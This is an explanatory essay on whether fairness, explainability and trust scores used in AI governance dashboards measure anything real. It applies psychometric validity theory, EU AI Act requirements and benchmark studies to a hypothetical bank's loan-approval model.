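# Do explanation, fairness and trust scores in AI governance measure anything real?

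## The scores on AI risk dashboards and what it means to validate them

An AI risk dashboard is a screen or report that sums up an AI system in a few numbers. Banks, employers, software vendors and public agencies use these numbers to show how a system treats different groups of people, how well anyone can explain its decisions and how far it deserves trust. Psychologists have been scoring properties that can't be observed directly, such as anxiety, for about a century, and have developed standards for deciding when to believe the scores. AI evaluators have given those standards limited attention, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents.

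A bank might use a model to approve or refuse consumer loans, with a dashboard that shows an impact ratio of 0.84, an explainability score of 0.78 and a trust score of 81 out of 100. The bank's risk officer would look at these figures before deciding whether to release the model or send it back to its developers. A manager might use them to choose between two vendors, and a financial supervisor might use them to decide which bank to inspect first, though few of these people would ever examine the model itself.

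European law gives such scores a formal role. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) explains that the provider of a high-risk system must describe the metrics it used to check for compliance and possible discrimination, and justify them as appropriate to that system. The Act neither defines "metrics" nor prescribes any, so the provider chooses them, and whoever later oversees the system must work with that choice.

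Some proposals tie scores more directly to action. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), a design for governing AI systems, includes an illustrative scorecard that sets a maximum of 0.05 on a measure of fairness drift and a minimum of 4 out of 5 on explainability. Staff would monitor both over time and interview users and affected communities. Based on those interviews, they could change a threshold, redesign a safeguard or refer the matter to a governance body.

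### Three kinds of score

A fairness score compares how a system treats different groups. For language models, the term also covers scores for how often a model gives stereotyped answers. One fairness score is the impact ratio. If the bank's model approves 42% of applicants under 25 and 50% of older applicants, its impact ratio is 42 divided by 50, or 0.84. Equal approval rates would give a ratio of 1. The bank's ratio is just above 0.80, a threshold that many tools take from a US guideline on hiring.

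An explanation score rates the quality of an explanation or of a method for producing explanations. The explanations are often feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for a model's output. SHAP and LIME are the dominant methods for computing these attributions.

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to calculate how much each player contributes to a joint result. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players. Suppose the bank's model gives a typical applicant a 70% chance of repaying and one applicant 40%, and that only two facts about her matter: the length of her loan and the state of her current account. The model gives 50% for her loan length with a typical account, and 65% for her account with a typical loan length. If the software adds loan length first, that input lowers the prediction by 20 percentage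 points and the account lowers it by another 10. If it adds the account first, the account lowers the prediction by 5 points and loan length by another 25. SHAP averages the two orders, assigning 22.5 points to loan length and 7.5 to the account, which add up to the 30-point gap. Real models have many more inputs and far too many possible orders, so the software usually uses shortcuts instead of calculating every order.

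LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each one through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to imitate the results, counting the closest copies most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Because LIME draws the copies at random, a second run on the same applicant can produce a different explanation.

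Both methods normally explain one decision at a time, and neither produces an explanation score. To get the dashboard's 0.78, someone would have to rate the explanations separately. They might use one of several formulas for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a given input, or they might ask customers whether the explanation was clear. A clear explanation can be wrong about the model, so the 0.78 is of little use to readers who do not know which of these it measures.

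A trust score combines several scores or governance records, such as whether the developer keeps proper documentation, into a single rating. Some companies sell these ratings, but it is often unclear what they measure. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that researchers tend to confuse trust, which is a state of mind, with trustworthiness, the properties of a system that would justify trust. A trust score of 81 could refer to either, and a system can easily have one without the other.

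### Two published examples

In December 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025), which rates the explainability of systems from 1 to 5 on five criteria and averages the results. The criteria are faithfulness, comprehensibility to people without technical training, consistency across similar inputs, accessibility (how little effort and how few resources it takes to get the explanation) and "optimization clarity", or usefulness to engineers. Novack works for Aiceberg, the company that contributed the article.

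| Kind of system, as rated by Novack | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Consistency | Accessibility | Optimization clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours (looks up the most similar past cases) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Transformers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Large language models | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Large language models with a nearest-neighbour monitor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 |

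Large language models average higher scores than transformers, which is odd because nearly all large language models are transformers. Their lead comes from comprehensibility and accessibility, because they write fluent accounts of their own reasoning on request. They do worse on faithfulness because those accounts do not always match what happened inside the model. The overall score would therefore mislead a risk officer who wanted to know why a model had refused a loan. Novack advises readers to balance the criteria according to context, and suggests that a healthcare model should do well on faithfulness and consistency. But he does not explain who assigned the ratings, whether a second rater agreed, or whether people made better decisions with the systems that scored higher. He also rates whole families of models, so a bank would still have to rate its own model.

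Teixeira and colleagues presented a dashboard backed by more data at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Part of it covers German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications that researchers often use to try out methods. They treated applicants under 25 as the disadvantaged group and calculated an impact ratio of 0.8338, almost the same as the imaginary bank's, and a gap of 11.85 percentage points in favourable outcomes. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the older applicants and 59% of the younger ones had a "good" credit label. The ratio describes the labels in the training data, not a model's decisions, but an overseer who saw 0.83 on a screen could easily take it for a measure of those decisions.

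The team asked 36 people in an academic setting to imagine themselves as applicants and compare explanations of three refusals. The explanations came from LIME, Shapley values, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the applicant to succeed. Respondents found the Shapley version the most understandable and realistic, so the team used it to study the refusals. Their answers are reasonable evidence of what readers like, but not of whether the explanations accurately reflected the model, which respondents had no means of judging. The paper is also inconsistent about the role of gender, which is a serious problem for anyone checking a lender for discrimination. It treats gender as a determining factor in refusals in the results, but as having little influence in the discussion.

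A simpler problem with the dashboard's composite "bias measure" is that its formula and stated ideal value don't match the results table. The text gives 1 as the ideal value, but the table treats lower values as better. The formula adds five weighted terms, but the table's figures match the sum of only two, 0.32 times the gap in approval rates and 0.12 times a gap in error rates. For age, before any correction, those gaps are 12.38% and 27.39%, which gives the printed 7.25%. The full formula could not produce a figure that low, because two of the missing terms pass a ratio through a sigmoid, which returns at least 0.5 for any ratio, so those two alone would contribute at least 12%. The underlying gaps may be sound, but someone who had only the composite and read it as the text describes would mistake an improvement for a deterioration.

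The last component is a checklist of 36 questions about how an organisation runs its AI project, with two points for a strong yes and one for a weak yes. The software totals the points by category and draws a chart. On accountability, a company with no mechanism for audit or redress gets zero, and so does a company that considers the question not applicable. A supervisor may need to treat these two companies quite differently.

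### The World Privacy Forum's 2023 review

Official guidance has helped to spread some of these methods. In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, published *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review of the tools that governments and international bodies were offering for assessing AI. Kaye and Dixon surveyed more than 30 tools and related documents, and examined in depth the 18 that fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. They also interviewed specialists and read the critical literature on fairness and explanation methods from 2017 onwards. Their research ended on 31 October 2023.

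Six of the 18 tools referred to SHAP, LIME or the Shapley values behind SHAP. The review's main text attributes all six to national governments, and Andrews's news report, *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, repeats this. But the review's appendix shows only four national tools, one from Chile, one from India and two from Singaporean agencies. The other two are a tool from the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD's catalogue of tools. A seventh tool mentioned a fairness toolkit containing a version of the US hiring guideline. In total, seven of the 18 tools (39%) referred to at least one measure the reviewers considered faulty or out of place.

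The references counted here vary a good deal. Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP as a plug-in, India's document only mentions the two methods, and one of the Singaporean papers warns that such techniques may themselves introduce bias. The count therefore shows how widely the methods had spread, but it is much weaker evidence of how many officials had relied on them wrongly.

Kaye and Dixon's larger worry was that unexamined tools could "create a false sense of confidence". They cite some evidence for this from a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values represented, and some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular. The OECD official responsible for AI governance told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns, but could not vet every tool in its catalogue and did not endorse any.

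The Forum promised to treat the review as a living document. The first of its follow-ups, *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), covered Canada's scored impact assessment. In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared tools in use in Canada, Chile and Singapore, and concluded that tools need assessment before release but that some faults may only come to light in use. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance* list of publications included no revised edition of the review in October 2025. The six-in-18 figure therefore describes government guidance at the time of the original review, not its present state.

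### What validation means

Psychologists faced the same difficulty decades earlier. By the early 1950s, American schools, hospitals and businesses were using many tests of intellect, personality and opinion, and the American Psychological Association had asked a committee to specify what a developer should investigate before publishing a test. Sometimes the investigation was easy, as when an employer wanted to know whether a test with wooden blocks identified good workers and could compare their scores with their later work.

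For a trait such as anxiety or rigidity, there is nothing so definite to compare a test score with. A psychiatrist could rate the patient, but that rating is also a guess. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. There is no obvious reason to trust that opinion over the test.

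A construct is a property, such as fairness or anxiety, that people can't observe directly and instead infer from things they can observe. Its operationalisation is the procedure or formula that turns it into a number. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support reading the resulting score as a measure of that construct.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an invented "test X". Students' scores on it correlate at .50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) This is enough to support using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students sweat over exams. However, X also correlates at .68 with an established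 anxiety scale and at .45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Only the anxiety interpretation fits all of these results.

Two of their conclusions also apply to dashboards. The first is that nobody should use a test to measure a trait until its proponent has shown that predictions made from it hold up. The second is that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". For example, the bank's 0.84 may be a good basis for inferring that younger applicants get fewer approvals, but a poor one for inferring that the model treats them fairly.

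Cronbach and Meehl were writing about attributes of people, and their argument may not fully apply to software, which can be inspected in ways that minds cannot. Counting approval rates, for example, requires no theory of constructs. A theory is needed when someone reads the count as "fair", or an average of ratings as "explainable", because those interpretations go beyond the arithmetic. Validation does not require a perfect yardstick. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch. It then proved steadier than touch, physicists worked out why, and people stopped using touch as the standard for temperature.

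The remaining terms are easier to understand with a familiar test, the PHQ-9 questionnaire. People report how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled them, scoring each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. *Psychosocial hazards, posttraumatic stress disorder, complex posttraumatic stress disorder, depression, and anxiety*, a study of British rail workers, cites a correlation of .84 between PHQ-9 totals taken 48 hours apart. The length of the interval matters. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder*, retested psychiatric patients after two weeks, by which time some might really have got better or worse.

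Convergent evidence means that scores meant to measure the same construct rise and fall together. Among people with multiple sclerosis, PHQ-9 totals correlate at .85 with another depression scale, according to the review *Psychometric properties of the PHQ-9 depression scale in people with multiple sclerosis*. Discriminant evidence means that scores meant to measure different constructs are less strongly correlated. The PHQ-9 asks about tiredness, which multiple sclerosis also causes, so its totals should follow other depression scores more closely than they follow fatigue scores.

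Two scores can also agree because their tests share a format, even if they don't measure the same construct. Psychologists call this a method effect. For example, two questionnaires filled in at one sitting may agree because some people tick high numbers on everything.

Criterion evidence shows that a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. For the PHQ-9, that outcome is usually a diagnosis from a structured psychiatric interview. The rail study cites figures showing that a cut-off of 9 identifies 95% of people with a major depressive episode and correctly rules out 84% of the others. Raising the cut-off to 15 correctly rules out 95% of the others but identifies only 68% of the cases. Evidence from one population does not automatically apply to another. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures for Depressive Symptoms in Adults with Spinal Cord Injury*, a review from October 2026,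 found that the PHQ-9 performed well against a blinded interview in that group, but the study it drew on included only 14 people with the diagnosis. The reviewers rated the evidence as of moderate certainty and declined to recommend a screening threshold based on it.

A score on an AI dashboard should predict an oversight-relevant property, meaning a fact about the system that would change what a person responsible for it ought to do. If the bank's model refuses creditworthy young applicants more often than equally creditworthy older ones, the risk officer ought to act, and a useful fairness score should help her detect the disparity.

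The checks on a score have a natural order. Someone first has to state what the score should show, because evidence can only count for or against a definite claim. The next check is on the formula that turns fairness or the quality of an explanation into a number. The third is whether repeated measurements give the same number, since there is little point in testing the score further if they don't. If they do, the score can be tested for whether it agrees with other scores for the same property and predicts what overseers need to know. A score that passes these checks when nobody has a reason to inflate it may fail once people do, so that is tested next. Trust ratings come last because any faults in the scores used to calculate them also affect the ratings.

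## Stating what a score is supposed to show

Validating a score starts with writing a claim about what it shows that could turn out to be false. The imaginary bank's dashboard gives its loan model an explainability score of 0.78. Many readers would take this to mean that the model is explainable, or fairly explainable, but nobody could prove that claim wrong because it doesn't specify who should be able to explain what, or how well.

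Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, extends Cronbach and Meehl's view that people validate inferences, not tests, to the uses of scores. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, reduces Kane's method to specifying the claims and then evaluating them. Kane does not count an interpretation as valid if it is not well defined, so the claim "the model is explainable" fails before anyone collects data.

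More ambitious claims need more evidence. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) gives the example of 20 questions about statistical hypothesis testing. A lecturer who treats the marks as a record of what students learned on a course might only need to check that the questions match the syllabus. A university that treats the same marks as a sign of statistical aptitude, or uses them to place students in programmes, needs much stronger evidence.

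A better claim for the bank would be that reviewers shown these explanations will notice when the model relies on a barred attribute, such as ethnicity. The bank could test this by training one version of the model to use ethnicity and another to ignore it, then counting how often reviewers can tell which is which.

The claim still has gaps. A reviewer who suspects every model will catch all the bad ones, so the claim needs a limit on false alarms. It should also settle whether a postcode that stands in for ethnicity counts. And it is about the explanations, while the dashboard shows a score for them. If reviewers do just as well with explanations that score 0.50, the explanations may be useful but the score is not. A fuller statement, with invented thresholds, might read:

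> When a loan model's explanations score 0.75 or higher, the bank's reviewers will identify at least 90% of models that use ethnicity or a close stand-in for it, and will wrongly flag no more than 10% of the others. Below 0.75, the reviewers will do worse. The risk officer will therefore send back any model whose explanations score below 0.75.

The first two sentences give the score's meaning and the third gives its use. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that these are separate concerns and that theorists have held back their field by calling both "validity". The bank's reviewers might perform exactly as the statement predicts, but the rule could still be bad if sending a model back meant keeping a worse one in service.

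### The decisions that scores inform

The right claim depends on the decision, because different overseers need to know different things.

| Decision | Who makes it | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Risk officer | Whether it relies on barred attributes or makes costly mistakes about particular groups |
| Investigate a bank | Financial supervisor | Which banks' models are most likely to have serious faults |
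| Override an output | Loan officer | Whether the model is wrong about this applicant |
| Answer an appeal | Complaints handler | Which facts led to this refusal, and whether the bank had them right |

If the 0.78 is an average over thousands of explanations, it might help the risk officer. It is little use to the loan officer, because the average could be high while the explanation for the applicant in front of her is badly wrong. The complaints handler also needs an accurate account of one case, in words the applicant can follow. The supervisor can use the score only if every bank calculates it the same way.

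Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, use a method from safety engineering to link scores to decisions. A measure describes some attribute of a system, and a criterion sets the acceptable range for that attribute. A value outside that range is a hazard, which may lead to harm. For example, the measure might be a lender's approval rate for each group, and the criterion might be that the rates are equal. Unequal rates would then be the hazard, and wrongly denied loans would be the harm.

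The team tried to trace this chain for 791 measures from 257 computing papers. Many came with no guidance on the threshold at which anyone should change a design or hold back a system. Of the 167 transparency measures, about two-thirds assessed the model or its output. The rest assessed how people interact with the output, which is what the bank's claim about its reviewers concerns. Of the 84 trust measures, 81 also assessed this interaction, which suggests that they mostly measure users' trust rather than whether the system deserves it.

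### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act set out what overseers of high-risk systems should be able to do. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions supplied with it must cover the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure that accuracy, and the system's known risks. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for specific groups and any features that help to explain its output.

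Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on such systems, and be able to disregard or override an output or stop the system.

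Article 14 is about what people can do, so a provider who offered the 0.78 as evidence of compliance would have to connect it to one of those abilities. Showing that customers liked the explanations would not be enough, but the provider would come much closer to what the article requires by showing that reviewers could use them to spot a model's reliance on ethnicity.

The bank does not have to comply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, as the National Law Review reports, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery, according to Leaseurope's *new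 application dates high risk ai system rules*.

### How often researchers define what they measure

Language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, offer some evidence of how often AI researchers take this first step. In *Measuring what Matters*, a separate study with the same main title as Rismani's, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Then 29 experts recorded what each paper set out to measure and how.

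The team illustrates the parts with a benchmark called GSM8K. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the right one. Because these parts are stated, someone who doubts that school problems are a good test of reasoning can see what to object to.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that what they measured had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Benchmarks of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness".

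Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, but the standard was lenient, and a paper could meet it by suggesting that its design better captured what users wanted. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers date from 2018 to 2024 and come from academic conferences, so the figures may not hold for the scores that vendors sell to banks.

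Bean and colleagues recommend that authors choose one definition of a contested idea and state what it excludes. For example, a reasoning benchmark could specify that repeating a memorised answer does not count as reasoning. The bank could likewise specify that an explanation that misdescribes the model does not count as good, even if customers find it clear.

### Whether the property has to exist

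Even when it is clear what a score is supposed to show, people disagree about what would make it a real measurement. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from its relations with other things, and Hathcoat points out that this does not require anxiety to exist as an entity in the world. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a stricter standard in *The Concept of Validity*: a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

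The best argument for this standard is that a score can easily correlate with something it doesn't measure. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability. A thermometer does measure temperature, because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute produces a score, not just what the score correlates with.

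Hathcoat describes one of their examples, in which children predict which way a balance scale will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different ages. A child who compares only the weights will get an item wrong if the answer depends on how far the weights are from the pivot. Researchers can write items that children using each strategy should get right or wrong, then check whether children's answers match the predicted patterns.

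This approach may suit software better than people. A psychologist cannot set someone's anxiety to a chosen level, but an engineer can train a series of models that rely on ethnicity to different degrees and see whether a score changes accordingly. Faithfulness is also a good candidate for a real property, since the model performed some calculation that an explanation can describe more or less accurately. Explainability is a weaker candidate because it depends partly on the reader.

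According to Hathcoat, extraversion might account for differences between people's answers without causing any change in one person's answers over time, if that person's extraversion stays constant. Similarly, a score that correctly ranks two vendors' models might not change when one of them gets worse. A manager choosing a vendor would therefore need different evidence from a risk officer monitoring a model.

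The main difficulty with this standard is showing that a score meets it. Hathcoat notes that Borsboom has given few details of how to establish that an attribute causes the scores. A statistical model with a hidden attribute may fit the data well, but models without one may also fit well. Borsboom and colleagues' definition also leaves out whether a score is useful for a particular decision, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

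Kane's approach does not require any claim about what exists. As Hathcoat explains, an employer can find out whether people can do a job without understanding how they do it. Similarly, the bank might find that models with low explainability scores lead to more successful appeals, and use the score as a warning sign without deciding whether explainability is a real property.

A relationship that nobody understands can end without warning. Suppose the low-scoring models had all come from one careless team. The score would predict appeals as long as that team kept building models in the same way, but might stop predicting them once other developers took over. Kane could fairly reply that the bank should have tested its assumption that the pattern would continue. But testing that assumption would lead the bank towards asking what causes the score, as Borsboom would want.

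### Counting the consequences

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, had already broadened the idea of validity to include the effects of using a test. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes six aspects of construct validity:

- the content aspect, which is whether the tasks are relevant and representative
- the substantive aspect, which is whether people use the mental processes that the theory says the tasks require
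- the structural aspect, which is whether the scoring reflects how the parts of the construct fit together
- the generalizability aspect, which is whether the scores mean the same across groups, settings and tasks
- the external aspect, which covers convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence
- the consequential aspect, which covers the intended and unintended effects of using the scores

Messick also says a test can go wrong in two general ways, by leaving out something important or by measuring something irrelevant. An explainability score based only on how clear customers find the explanations leaves out whether the explanations are accurate. If raters give higher marks to longer explanations regardless of quality, the score also measures length.

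Messick held that the bad effects of using a test count against its validity only if they come from a flaw in the test. For example, if some students get low marks on a maths exam because they struggle to read its difficult wording, that counts against the exam's validity. If the exam measures their maths accurately and the marks still keep them off a course, Messick would call that a problem of social policy.

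The same distinction applies at the bank. Suppose a new model would approve more creditworthy people with short credit histories, but the risk officer rejects it for its low explainability score. If the score was low because the formula penalises models with many inputs, the lost loans are evidence against the score. If it was low because the explanations misdescribed the model, the score detected a real flaw, and the bank has to decide how many of those loans it would give up for accurate explanations.

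Some measurement specialists object that including consequences makes the concept of validity too broad. Hathcoat points out that Borsboom's definition excludes them, which allows a test to be valid and still have undesirable effects. Messick replies that value judgments were always part of testing and that his framework makes them explicit. Both sides can agree that someone should study the consequences, so for an overseer the dispute is mostly about what to call that work. Messick's rule is useful either way, because it helps distinguish a faulty score from an accurate but unwelcome one.

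Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, applies Messick's ideas to AI. Her central argument is that choosing a measure is a governance decision, though often an unacknowledged one. Her example is a hiring tool that measures an employee's quality by their average salary over the past three years. Women and members of some ethnic groups tend to earn less, so the tool would treat existing pay gaps as differences in quality. The choice of salary therefore helps determine who gets hired, even though a developer might regard it as a technical detail.

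Jacobs argues that labels matter too, because fairness is a contested idea. A company that calls its system "fair" under a narrow definition may make unequal outcomes look acceptable and so harder to challenge. This is plausible, but Jacobs offers arguments and examples rather than data on how often it happens. Even if it is rare, her practical lesson is that the bank should record who chose the measure and what they assumed, so that others can question the choice.

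### Scores that only summarise their parts

The scores discussed so far are meant to reveal a hidden property, and psychologists call them reflective. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) gives the example of a questionnaire on autonomy at work, with items such as "Making my own decisions". The theory is that people agree with the items because they feel autonomous. Each item's score is x = λξ + δ, where ξ is the hidden property, λ is the strength of its effect on that item, and δ is everything else that affects the answer. Since all the items depend on ξ, they should correlate with one another, and removing one should not change what the questionnaire measures.

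In a formative score, by contrast, the parts determine the total. For example, a score for a person's exposure to stress might count events such as divorce, a house move and a change of job. These events need not correlate, and leaving out divorce would change what the total means.

*Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators*, a study of children's behaviour problems, quotes a simple test for whether an indicator is part of what is being measured or only a sign of it. The test is to imagine the indicator changing and ask whether the thing being measured would change as a result. A divorce adds to someone's exposure to stress, but ticking a different box on a questionnaire does not give anyone more autonomy.

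Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, divide the formative category into two kinds. In the first, the parts cause a hidden variable that also has other causes, so the parts do not fully determine it. In the second, the total is a weighted sum of the parts, C = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with no error term. These parts need not share a concept, and the weights are chosen for convenience. An average of unrelated governance ratings is of the second kind.

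On the index view, the most permissive about what "real" requires, a formative score does not need to reflect any hidden property. The bank's impact ratio of 0.84 is correct if the count of approvals is correct, just as a shopping bill is correct if the prices add up to the total. There is no point in asking whether the bill measures an underlying attribute of the shopping. An index can be very useful to an overseer who knows what went into it and does not read more into it than that.

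Edwards's main objection is that a score that adds up unlike things is ambiguous. He compares it to a survey item that asks for a single rating of an employee's performance, dedication and helpfulness. A middling answer could mean the employee is average on all three, or excellent on one and poor on another. Most survey designers would split the item, and Edwards sees no reason to accept the same ambiguity when a researcher creates it by adding three separate answers.

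He also shows that weights alone do not determine what a total represents, because parts that vary more have more influence. Suppose the bank averages ratings of clarity and faithfulness with equal weights, and the two are unrelated. If clarity has a standard deviation of 20 points across the bank's models and faithfulness has one of 5, clarity accounts for about 94% of the variance in the average. The risk officer would think she was comparing models on both qualities when she was mostly comparing them on clarity.

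A vendor should have to say whether an explainability score is reflective or formative before anyone looks at the correlations between its parts. Otherwise, if the parts don't correlate, the vendor could excuse this by claiming that the score was a formative index all along. Edwards rejects this reasoning because low correlations might just mean that the score is a badly designed reflective measure.

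### Doubts about the word "interpretability"

Some critics think explainability scores have no single property to measure. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that researchers use "interpretability" for several properties. One is that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. Another is that software can produce a helpful explanation afterwards. A short list of lending rules has the first property, while a huge neural network might have only the second.

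The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that the term is too unclear to be as useful as people expect, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of some other goal, which they can often achieve without it. If the bank wants to avoid discrimination, for example, it could compare the model's decisions for different groups without explaining any of them.

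This criticism applies to Novack's scorecard, which combines very different qualities into a single average. But when a word covers several things, some of them may still be measurable. "Health" is at least as vague as "interpretability", and doctors can still measure blood pressure. The critics have a strong case against a single score for interpretability, but a much weaker one against a score for faithfulness or for how often reviewers notice a barred attribute.

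### Which checks would settle the matter

These disagreements affect which evidence an overseer should ask for. In the table, the entries for Borsboom, Kane and Messick follow from their definitions of validity, and the other entries are the most natural readings of the remaining positions.

| View | Evidence that would be decisive | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Borsboom and colleagues: the property must exist and cause the score | Changing the property changes the score, through a process that researchers understand | Agreement with other scores, or successful prediction |
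| Kane: the stated interpretation and use need support | Tests of each assumption in the statement, especially the doubtful ones | Evidence for a different interpretation or use |
| Messick and Jacobs: consequences also count | The same tests, plus a check on whether any harm comes from a flaw in the score | A single correlation, however high |
| Index view: the score only summarises its parts | The parts are the right ones for the purpose, and someone recorded and combined them correctly | Correlations between the parts |
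| Lipton and Krishnan: "interpretability" is not one thing | A test of one specific ability or property | Any result for interpretability as a whole |

One experiment on the bank's score of 0.78 would largely satisfy most of these people. Engineers would build models that rely on ethnicity to different degrees, generate explanations with several methods, score the explanations, and ask reviewers which models use ethnicity. Borsboom would want to know whether explanations that hid a model's reliance on ethnicity scored lower because they hid it. Kane would check whether reviewers detected that reliance better when the explanations had higher scores. Lipton and Krishnan could accept the result because it does not depend on the word "interpretability". Messick and Jacobs would still want to know what happened after the bank started using the score.

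No such experiment can be run on the trust score of 81 until someone decides what kind of score it is. If it is an index of governance records, the bank can check the records and the sum, but cannot conclude from them that the model is trustworthy. If it is meant to reflect trustworthiness, the vendor has to define trustworthiness and show that the score responds to it. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* treats trust and governance quality as constructs whose meaning depends on how the indicators relate to them.

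Kane's standard is the minimum for anyone who has to act on a score, because the decision needs support whether or not the property the score is meant to measure exists. Meeting it may not be enough for a risk officer, who will mostly apply the score to models that were not in any validation study. She needs a reason to expect the score to work for those models too, and the best reason would be evidence of what makes the score rise or fall.

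## Turning fairness into a number

The imaginary bank calculated its impact ratio of 0.84 by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. It could have calculated several other fairness scores for the same model and applicants, and some might have shown a much larger gap or none. The risk officer has to know what a formula counts before she can decide whether it supports her claim.

### What the formulas count

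Suppose the model flags applicants as likely to default, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. Every applicant then belongs to one of four classes:

- true positives (TP), whom the model flags and who would have defaulted
- false positives (FP), whom the model flags but who would have repaid
- false negatives (FN), whom the model passes but who default
- true negatives (TN), whom the model passes and who repay

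The common formulas for comparing groups all use these counts.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | Share of the group that the model flags |
| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate / the comparison group's | How the two shares compare |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of defaulters that the model flags |
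| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of reliable payers that the model flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged applicants who would have defaulted |

A system passes a test of equal precision if its precision is the same in both groups. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is 1 minus the true positive rate, so if one is equal across groups, the other is too.

An impact ratio also depends on which decision someone counts. If the bank refuses 10% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of refusal rates is 0.50, which looks alarming, but the ratio of approval rates (90% to 95%) is about 0.95, which looks fine. If a dashboard shows only "impact ratio", readers can't tell which one it means.

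### One system, two passes and two failures

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group A would default, and 25 of 100 from group B. These rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. In both groups, the model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 20 | |
| False positives | 10 | 5 | |
| False negatives | 10 | 5 | |
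| True negatives | 40 | 70 | |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% | No |
| Selection (flag) rate | 50% | 25% | No |

The vendor could truthfully tell the bank that a flag means the same thing in both groups and that the model catches the same share of defaulters in each, but a reliable payer from group A would also be right to complain that the model was three times as likely to flag her as it was to flag a reliable payer from group B.

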